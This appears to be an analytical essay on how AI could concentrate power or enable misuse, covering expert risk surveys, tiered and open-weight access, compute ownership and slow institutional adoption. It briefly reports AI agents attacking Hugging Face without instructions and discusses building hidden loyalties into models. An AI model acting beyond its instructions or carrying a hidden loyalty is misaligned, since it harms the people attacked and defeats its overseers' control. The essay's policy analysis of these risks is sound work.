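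In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts a broader question about a much shorter period. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from power centralisation by 2030 at 18%, with an uncertainty range of 12% to 25%. The range for weapons and cyberattacks is 15% to 28%, which overlaps so much with the first that the study can't really show which danger is greater. When the experts named their three main concerns, 27% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 24% chose power centralisation and 22% chose disinformation and influence.

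These figures need more caution than the total number of experts suggests. Each expert estimated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people answered for each risk. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than practised forecasters do. They also warn that some risks, including power centralisation, have no historical record for checking estimates.

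One expert called power centralisation perhaps the most persistent risk, because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to profit from it, and technical fixes alone can't easily reverse that.

### Machines that can refuse

If machines replace the people who carry out orders, the machines could be trained to refuse illegal ones. Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law, refuse to help with coups and refuse to insert hidden loyalties into other systems. For the armed forces, it suggests that no one person should control enough autonomous weapons to seize power, that several people should have to approve orders to large groups of machines, and that there should be an off-switch independent of the AI. It also considers, more tentatively, a ban on autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any rebellion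 at home.

Judging whether an order is legal is hard for people too, and generals may not want weapons that can refuse orders. Refusal by machines would also vary less than refusal by soldiers, because a hundred copies of one model, given the same order and the same legal excuse, would probably all make the same decision. They would resemble the army with shared expectations, which almost always holds together or falls apart as a whole. A president who found one excuse that the model accepted would probably get every copy to obey. Buying systems from several independent developers, as Forethought also proposes, would restore some of the variety that human soldiers provide, unless the developers all used the same model to design their systems.

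A leader powerful enough to stage a coup might remove these protections first. Forethought replies that some are difficult to remove alone, since a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and that many people would seize power only if it were easy. This reply is reasonable for an ambitious official in a working democracy, but it offers little to people living under a dictatorship, because the dictator would choose both the supplier and the rules.

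Sharing AI widely would protect against a coup but could also help terrorists, so Forethought would share some abilities more widely than others. It would make AI skill in planning and political strategy public wherever possible, so that an opposition party has the same abilities available as the president. Hacking ability would go first to the people who defend critical systems. Several branches of government would oversee AI that designs weapons, and the public would have no access to it.

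## Who has access to the strongest systems

Giving everyone the strongest AI would make a disturbed loner more capable, but also opposition parties, hospital security teams and rival companies. Restricting it to a few people would leave weaker systems for the loner and for anyone who might need to resist those few. The access premise is the hardest of the five to assess because a fact that makes one harm less likely often makes another more likely.

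### Three ways access could be distributed

A developer that was years ahead of everyone else could monitor its customers and refuse to help attackers, and nobody it turned away could find an equally good supplier. Attacks by individuals would be limited to what older models allow. But the developer itself, or the government that controls it, could spy on people or break into networks, and no outsider would have AI good enough to find out. This is the exclusive access that Forethought fears could lead to a coup. The danger depends on who is ahead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues against pausing AI development partly because authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first.

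If five companies had equally capable systems, none could easily dominate the others, but one company's refusal would protect people less because a dangerous customer could try the other four. If each company had an 80% chance of turning that customer away and they decided independently, the chance that all five would refuse is only about 33% (0.8⁵). Competition might also lower the 80%, since careful checks cost money and lose sales. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei warns of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. Five equally matched companies also wouldn't be much of a check on a government that had authority over all of them.

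No company can deny people access to a capable open-weight model, and users can remove its guardrails, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out. Small groups could use such models to commit more fraud, harassment and hacking. Suppliers would lose power over their customers, who could run the models without them. The effect on governments is less clear. A small country would have AI that no foreign company could switch off. But dictators could also use these models without any company monitoring them, and they usually have more computing power than dissidents.

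| Who has the strongest AI | Misuse that grows | Misuse that shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| One developer, far ahead | Spying, hacking and seizures of power by the developer or its government | Attacks by individuals and small groups |
| Several developers at the same level | Misuse by customers who can look for a willing supplier | Domination by any one developer |
| Everyone, through open-weight models | Fraud, harassment and attacks by small groups, and unmonitored use by governments | Abuse of a supplier's power over its customers |

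The situation in December 2026 combines elements of all three. Several leading companies have similarly capable models, open-weight models are some months behind, and the leading companies also have stronger models they haven't released.

### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open-weight models do now. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January, using an index that combines many tests. The difference in scores was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, the lag had been around three months.

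For attacks, a model's hacking ability matters more than its overall average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has the newest measurement, from October 2026. The best open-weight model at hacking was GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, and it matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

Government testers had got similar results for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, which came out in June. AISI, the British institute that built Zero Energy, found GLM-5.2 four months behind on narrow hacking tasks and seven months behind on long attacks against simulated networks. AISI's earlier internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as a closed model from February, and about as capable overall as one from December 2025. By CAISI's estimates, then, open-weight models lag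 less in hacking than in overall ability. Epoch AI found the opposite, so a difference of a month or two probably means little. A range of four to seven months fits all these results.

The lag gives a rough estimate of how long defenders have. GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that broke into Zero Energy, came out in September 2026. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, one of them could do the same in March or April 2027, and nobody could monitor how people used it. The estimate is rough because an average lag is a poor predictor of the lag on any single test, and a developer could decide not to publish such a model.

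Older capabilities can also do a lot of harm. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned fixes from six releases into working attacks, for about $1,000 each.

### Models that only their developers can use

Comparisons with public models understate how far open-weight models trail the best AI in existence. In December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) charted how well Anthropic's models predict text, in response to a similar chart from OpenAI. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, on a measure of overall ability. OpenAI's chart also ends with an unreleased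 model from November.

In Anthropic's August risk report, an unreleased model scored 62.8% on a test of how well AI can substitute for the company's own researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 (Zvi 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Zvi suggests that Anthropic may have withheld the model because it was too specialised for other uses, too dangerous, or too likely to speed up competitors.

None of these figures converts neatly into months or into a list of what the unreleased models can do, and outsiders have trouble finding out more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually good access to the company, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were meant to protect information that could accelerate other developers. The concern is reasonable, but the information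 people need to judge a company's lead may also help its rivals close it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs" and proposes figures that companies could publish, such as how they divide up their computing power.

### What distillation does to a lead

In distillation, a developer collects large numbers of answers from a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer gets some of the benefit of the other company's research without paying for it. Distillation can shorten a lead considerably, but a developer that relied on it alone would find it hard to overtake the model it was copying.

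In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported that month. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

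How much a company gains by keeping a model to itself depends on how its rivals catch up. Suppose a developer uses a new model internally for three months before selling access, and its rivals need another six months to match it, which puts them nine months behind. If they depend on distillation, which means training on the model's outputs, the developer can extend its lead by not releasing the model. If they rely mainly on their own research, they will catch up anyway, and secrecy will mostly keep the public from knowing what is coming.

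Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Either steady copying or good independent research with fewer chips could produce that pattern.

### Why computing power matters when anyone can copy a model

Someone who downloads an open-weight model has everything except the computers to run it on a large scale. The number of copies that can work at once depends on the hardware:

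copies at once = number of chips × copies per chip

A small group with eight H100s, Nvidia chips common in AI data centres, can run the same open-weight model as a large company. But OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If it devoted them all to that model, it could run nearly 218,000 copies for every one the group could.

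How much price limits access depends on the project. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* states that Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens (word fragments) it reads and $40 per million it writes. Those prices give a rough idea of what large projects would cost.

| Project | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| One break-in at AISI's hardened test network | $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Reading transcripts of 100 million five-minute phone calls | $800,000 |
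| Running a million agents for a day | $173 million |

The phone calls come from the earlier surveillance example, which assumes that people speak 150 words a minute and that three words make four tokens. The last row assumes each agent writes 50 tokens a second and leaves out the cost of what it reads. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that open-weight models are much cheaper to run, so someone who didn't need the best model could pay far less.

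Computing power hardly limits a lone hacker. Listening to every phone call would cost about $290 million a year, which many governments could afford but a criminal gang could not. Running a million agents would cost about $63 billion a year, more than the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on computing in 2026. Publishing a model's parameters gives small attackers nearly everything they need, but it doesn't give an opposition party the means to match a government that has replaced its civil service with AI. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that open models may fail to spread power if people need capital to use or profit from them.

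Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from these companies and others. A cloud company could therefore restrain an AI developer by refusing to renew its contract, but it might also use that leverage for its own ends.

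The leading developers don't yet use most of the world's AI computing power, but Epoch AI thinks they may take a much larger share within a few years. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reports that demand for AI's output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. If that continues, the owners of the chips will increasingly decide whose projects can run.

Training a model seems to be less of an obstacle than running millions of copies. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, which is fewer than many people had assumed. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took even less computing power, according to Epoch AI's data. It used about a tenth of the estimated amount for GPT-5 and scored almost as well, though the GPT-5 estimate is speculative. These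 figures leave out the experiments before a final training run, but they suggest that trailing developers can keep producing good models even if a few companies own most of the chips.

### One model under two sets of conditions

A developer can make one version of a model widely available and restrict another. Anthropic sells one underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which any paying customer can use, and as Claude Mythos 5.2, which is for approved organisations. It did the same with the first generation, which Anthropic (2026) described as two configurations of one model.

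Fable checks for dangerous requests about hacking and biology. In most of Anthropic's applications, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged hacking questions, and Opus 5 answers the flagged biology questions. Security teams and life scientists whose work these checks disrupt can apply for looser restrictions. Anthropic also keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse.

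Anthropic at first considered its Mythos model too disruptive for any existing safeguards and gave access to only a handful of organisations. Less than three months later, in June 2026, it released a public version with new safeguards, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, though Fable 5.2 remains on sale. The company wants its safety and security measures to keep pace with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the pause will last until the company has better systems for flagging harmful use.

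Tiered access has a clear advantage over publishing a model's parameters, because the company can still improve its filters, investigate suspicious customers and cut them off. Tiered access can also give defenders a head start, which ends when open-weight models catch up, or sooner if attackers bypass the filters or steal access. A pause before wider release lengthens that head start only if approved defenders can use the new model during the pause.

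Giving access only to selected defenders will leave many others out. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. It didn't need permission from any AI company, including OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic named Papadatos replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. Both points are sound, and together they suggest that open models help defenders who have the staff to use them and leave the rest more exposed.

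### Who gets to decide

A company that chooses which organisations may use the best hacking tools also chooses which can use them for defence. A bank or small country left off the list cannot appeal to a court. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* argues that the safeguards on Fable 5 suggest Anthropic means to protect or entrench its lead, and objects that some of them changed the model's behaviour without the user being told.

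Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. The release pause is some evidence for this, since a company earns nothing from a model it doesn't sell. However, the company can still use the model for its own research, so a pause may reduce its sales while extending its technical lead. Even a company with excellent motives would be making decisions for people who had no say in them.

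In an August 2026 interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a broader version of this objection, warning that a handful of companies or people might control AI and leave everyone else without a voice (Wheatley 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in…*). He also fears that AI could escape human control, but thinks this fear could itself lead to concentrated control, because frightened people may conclude that "we should trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley takes this as a reference to Amodei.

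OpenAI has published only its weaker models and keeps closed its most powerful ones, which are among those that a handful of people control. Altman is right that fear can lead people to accept restrictions they would otherwise resist, but given OpenAI's practice, his warning is a weak argument for open weights.

Governments have begun to influence who gets access. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes several American interventions in 2026. Officials stopped Anthropic from widening access to Project Glasswing, told OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 models, and imposed export controls on Fable 5 that temporarily took it off the market. Some closed models are now reviewed for hacking risks under a voluntary government framework, but it reportedly doesn't cover open-weight models, which have no company controlling access to them.

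Leicht thinks the security case for restrictions is strong and that governments will keep adding them. He worries that each one, reasonable in itself, moves more power to the president and the intelligence agencies. He also thinks such control could last, because chips and data centres are easy to find and a government could use AI to monitor them. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that restrictions can hold, because the techniques are common knowledge. The small amount of computing power used to train Kimi K2.5 supports their doubts about restricting training. Leicht's argument is stronger for large-scale use, which needs far more hardware.

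He proposes dividing the authority instead of leaving it with one body. Civilian agencies would share it with the intelligence services, Congress would pass at least a minimal law, and independent evaluators would test the models. Amodei also wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. They could tell the public whether a company was withholding a model for good reasons, provided the company had no right to remove their evidence, as Anthropic had with METR's.

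## How fast institutions adopt AI, and which harms must wait for them

A government that can buy the best AI still has to change how its ministries, courts and army work before it can do without the people in them. Such changes usually take a long time. If AI is no exception, the public will have years to notice and resist any concentration of power that depends on replacing officials or soldiers. A fraudster, by contrast, has nothing to reorganise and can start using a new model the day it comes out.

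### From a new model to a changed institution

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning that it will spread over decades, as electricity and computers did, not that its effects will be small. They distinguish four steps that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the social process by which use spreads, and it can require new kinds of organisation, habits and laws.

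Each step has its own speed limits. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan lists these limits and the evidence that would show progress.

| Step | Evidence of progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Benchmark scores | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation | Trials of how much a product helps its users | Capable models are still unreliable |
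| Early adoption | Surveys of use | People need time to learn, and worry about safety |
| Adaptation by society | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

A language model that passes the bar exam shows progress only in the top row, because lawyers' daily work isn't answering exam questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most serious. They had earlier collected about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, for example to assess criminal risk or possible child maltreatment. Most used decades-old statistical methods, partly because complex models are hard to test. A sepsis-detection tool from the health-records company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing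 it was partly detecting the doctor's diagnosis.

Caution also slows learning. A chess program can play itself millions of times without hurting anyone, but a self-driving car has to learn on real roads, and its makers can expand the trials only as it becomes safer. This process took more than two decades. Much of what a new employee has to learn about an organisation isn't written down, so an AI product that works in one ministry may need a lot of adjustment in the next.

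### Do people wait until AI is safe?

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) replies that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI is adopted. Shortly before the paper appeared, the chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours after what the paper describes as an untested update. Its makers briefly took it down, and millions of people then went back to asking it factual questions. This is a fair example of public tolerance for bad AI, but it doesn't show that people would tolerate similar failures where the stakes are higher, such as in a hospital.

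The reply's argument about medicine is better. On this account, professionals can use general-purpose AI for consequential work without any institution deciding to adopt it. To adopt a sepsis predictor, a hospital has to hold meetings, spend millions of dollars, connect the software to its systems and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT can just open it. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

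Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that diffusion depends on how long people use a tool and for what, not just on whether they have access to it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Doctors also remain liable for malpractice, whatever advice they get from a chatbot.

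The 76% and the 12% probably measure different things, since a "clinical decision" could include checking the usual dose of a drug. To settle the argument, we would need to know how often doctors changed a treatment because of AI, which neither figure measures.

The two sides also disagree about whether hours of use matter. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that most people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that a single session with a chatbot could have produced President Trump's 2025 tariff rates. Several news outlets had noticed that four popular chatbots recommended much the same formula. The government denies using AI to set the rates but hasn't said who calculated them. Whether or not it used AI, a well-placed adviser can give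 AI a lot of influence with only a few hours of use.

The reply shows that individuals adopt AI without waiting for it to be safe. It offers much less evidence that institutions have handed authority to AI, which matters more for power concentration. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with ChatGPT, or an official who drafts letters with it, can still refuse to carry out a bad plan.

### A few users or a whole institution

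Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has 10,000 fraudsters who each talk to 20 people a day, and an army of 500,000. If 5% of the fraudsters adopt AI and each of them can then talk to 2,000 people a day, the total rises from 200,000 conversations a day to 1.19 million, almost six times as many. If AI also takes over 5% of the jobs in the army, the president still needs 475,000 soldiers, any of whom can refuse an order.

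Misuse grows as more people adopt AI and as each of them can do more with it. A ruler, however, will still need many other people until adoption is nearly complete.

| Project | Who has to adopt AI | Likely delay from slow diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, hacking or harassment | One person or a small group | Almost none |
| Influence operation | One office | Almost none |
| Monitoring a population | One or two agencies that already hold the data | Some |
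| Replacing officials | Many government offices | Long |
| Replacing soldiers | An army and its suppliers | Long, but perhaps much shorter in wartime |
| Making most workers unnecessary | Most employers | Longest |

Slow adoption of AI is therefore good evidence against a sudden concentration of power that depends on replacing a workforce, but hardly any evidence against misuse. It is weaker evidence against mass surveillance than against that kind of power concentration, because a ruler who wants to read everyone's messages needs only one compliant agency to adopt AI.

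In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept either one alone. Their 2025 essay also lists mass surveillance, authoritarianism and concentration of power among the risks that become more important if AI is a normal technology.

The essay relies on defences at the point of attack to counter misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to tell marketing from phishing, so Narayanan and Kapoor trust email filters, browser warnings and staff training more than training the model to refuse. These defences have worked against human attackers for decades. But improved versions have to spread through the same slow institutions as every other use of AI, so misuse may get worse for a time, as with the hospital that is slow to install repairs, whatever the eventual balance between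 offence and defence.

The essay also excludes military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. That is sensible for a study of the civilian economy, but it leaves out the institution that matters most in a coup. Slow adoption in hospitals is poor evidence that armies will adopt AI slowly. Armies have long procurement cycles and good reasons to fear weapons that fail, but unlike hospitals, they also have enemies who may adopt AI first.

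The AI Futures Project counts the military, government and AI companies as the three most important adopters. It notes that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in 2025, more than a year earlier than the project's scenario had assumed. The contracts are evidence that the department wants to use AI, but not that AI has taken over any soldier's job, so outsiders still know little about how fast the military is adopting it.

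### Wide use, mostly shallow

Use has grown a good deal since the figures in the 2025 essay. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, based on nationally representative surveys, found that 60.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2026. It also found that 40.5% of workers used it on the job, and that it took up 5.3% of all working hours. In a 40-hour week, that is about two hours per worker, or about five per worker who uses AI. The time saved was 2.1% of working hours, or about 50 minutes a week.

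The AI Futures Project predicted that its adoption figures would only rise, and on these measures it was right. But few jobs have changed beyond recognition. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls current adoption "widespread but shallow". People use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it.

Estimates of AI adoption by firms vary widely because they count different firms. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026* that this figure comes from the transactions of businesses covered by the payments company Ramp. These businesses may not be typical.

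The US Census Bureau sends a much broader survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, asking whether they used AI in any part of their business in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six most recent surveys and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI, compared with 21% to 24% in the size groups below 50 employees. Older Census figures aren't comparable, because until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services.

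AI adoption in health care and social assistance rose from 18.1% to 27.6% over the same period, slightly ahead of the average. This is surprising if caution holds back adoption wherever mistakes can kill. But a clinic that uses AI to book appointments counts the same as one that uses it to diagnose patients, so Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about the dangerous uses.

The most relevant evidence on replacing people comes from a more detailed Census survey from the winter of 2025–26. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report that 57% of firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions, such as sales. Firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in building it into their operations were more likely to report a fall in employment. Individual workers' use of AI for their own tasks had no significant link with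 job losses once those two factors were accounted for.

That is a correlation, and firms that were already planning cuts may have invested in AI for that reason. It still fits the diffusion argument well. Before an institution can do without its staff, its managers have to redesign the work around AI rather than just give everyone a chatbot, and so far few have done so.

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They expected it to cut employment by an average of 0.7% over the next three years.

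### Fewer jobs for beginners

If AI were starting to replace workers, the people whom firms have not yet hired might be affected first. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied American payroll records from the company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations by how much of the work a language model could do. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations had fallen about 11% since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. In the other three-fifths, employment of people the same age had grown about 10%. The exposed group was therefore about 19% smaller than it would have been if it had kept pace:

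1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 0.19

The gap was 15% a year earlier. It comes mainly from reduced hiring and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks rather than to help with them. More experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses.

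They warn that these patterns don't prove AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller effect than data from ADP's clients, which are disproportionately large firms. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued against an AI explanation when an earlier version of the study put the decline at 16%. The gap has kept widening since then, long after interest rates peaked, which makes high rates a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out other causes.

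Firms' survey answers give little support for a large effect of AI on employment. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, cites a Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26 that asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over six months. Of those businesses, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease, and 95.7% no change. But the survey may miss some of the effect, because a manager who decides not to replace a junior employee may not think of AI as the reason.

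Four Federal Reserve economists reviewed the American evidence, mostly in June, and judged the effects on the labour market so far to be small and somewhat mixed (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). Executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed in four countries expected AI to cut jobs slightly over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

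Reduced hiring is a slow way for a ruler to become independent of people. A ministry that loses 5% of its staff each year and replaces none would still have about 77% of them after five years and 60% after ten. But because nobody is dismissed, there may be no strike or court case to draw attention to the change, and the young people who never joined can't report what the ministry does.

### Inside the AI companies

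AI companies have adopted their own products much faster than other institutions have. As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading companies. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, reports that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code had written about 90% of its own code. Microsoft's chief executive said that AI was writing 30% of the company's code in 2025.

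Most of the usual obstacles to adopting AI quickly are weak in AI companies. The staff know how to use AI, they can try a new model before anyone else, and few regulations govern how they do their research. Programs are also relatively easy to test, so a mistake usually does less harm than it would in a hospital. The AI Futures Project therefore expects these companies to use AI to improve their AI long before the rest of the economy has fully adopted the current models.

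Even when AI writes most of the code, people may still do much of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in June 2026 that coding agents have not replaced software engineers and won't, and in August they concluded from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. OpenAI reported that its own agents completed just under half of research tasks lasting a few hours, which also leaves plenty for people to do.

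Even so, slow adoption gives little protection against dangers that start inside an AI company, such as its head building a hidden loyalty into the next model. The company could replace many of its researchers with AI years before a ministry could replace its officials. To take control of a country, the company's head would still need the government or the army to adopt the model, or a way to break into their systems. Slow adoption elsewhere would therefore delay the later stages of the plot, but the early stages, when a suspicious colleague could most easily expose it, might still happen quickly.

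### A lasting brake or only a delay

Electricity is the main precedent for slow diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the economic historian Paul David, who found that electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little from installing electricity in their old buildings. The large gains came when they redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they trained and organised their workers.

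This history supports the claim that a powerful technology can be widely available long before institutions make full use of it. It also fits the Census finding that job losses are associated more with reorganisation than with individual use. But electricity did eventually transform factories, so the precedent suggests a delay and gives no reason to think that institutions will always need as many people as they do now.

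The history of electrification also can't show how long the delay will be for AI. Adoption could be faster because most offices already have the computers they need to use AI, while factories needed new wiring, machines and buildings to use electricity. AI can also write much of the software that connects it to an organisation's records, whereas electricity couldn't help anyone redesign a factory. But adoption could be slower because AI can make errors, such as inventing a legal precedent, that firms adopting electricity didn't have to worry about. Electrification also gave many factory workers more autonomy, and AI may not do the same for soldiers or civil servants.

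*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and reveals little about the technology or about the world 50 years from now. That is right about the long run, but the state of institutions is what matters to someone who fears a coup within the next few years. A ten-year delay in adoption would be long enough to pass laws on military AI and test whether they work.

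The delay would be much shorter if AI began to improve itself rapidly. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to help its owners overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits lie outside the technology, so no improvement in its design can remove them. In a footnote to their 2025 guide, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves such self-improvement. Narayanan (2026) makes a similar reservation in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defending the framework "unless and until" there is some break with the past, although he adds that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

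How long a limit lasts also depends on what causes it. Lack of skill and awkward software should become less of an obstacle as AI improves, though this can take a very long time. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. But a law that requires a human judge to sign every search warrant can stay in force however good AI becomes, so it would continue to limit a police force that obeys the law. A president with a loyal majority could repeal it, and one without a majority could ignore it if nobody could enforce it.
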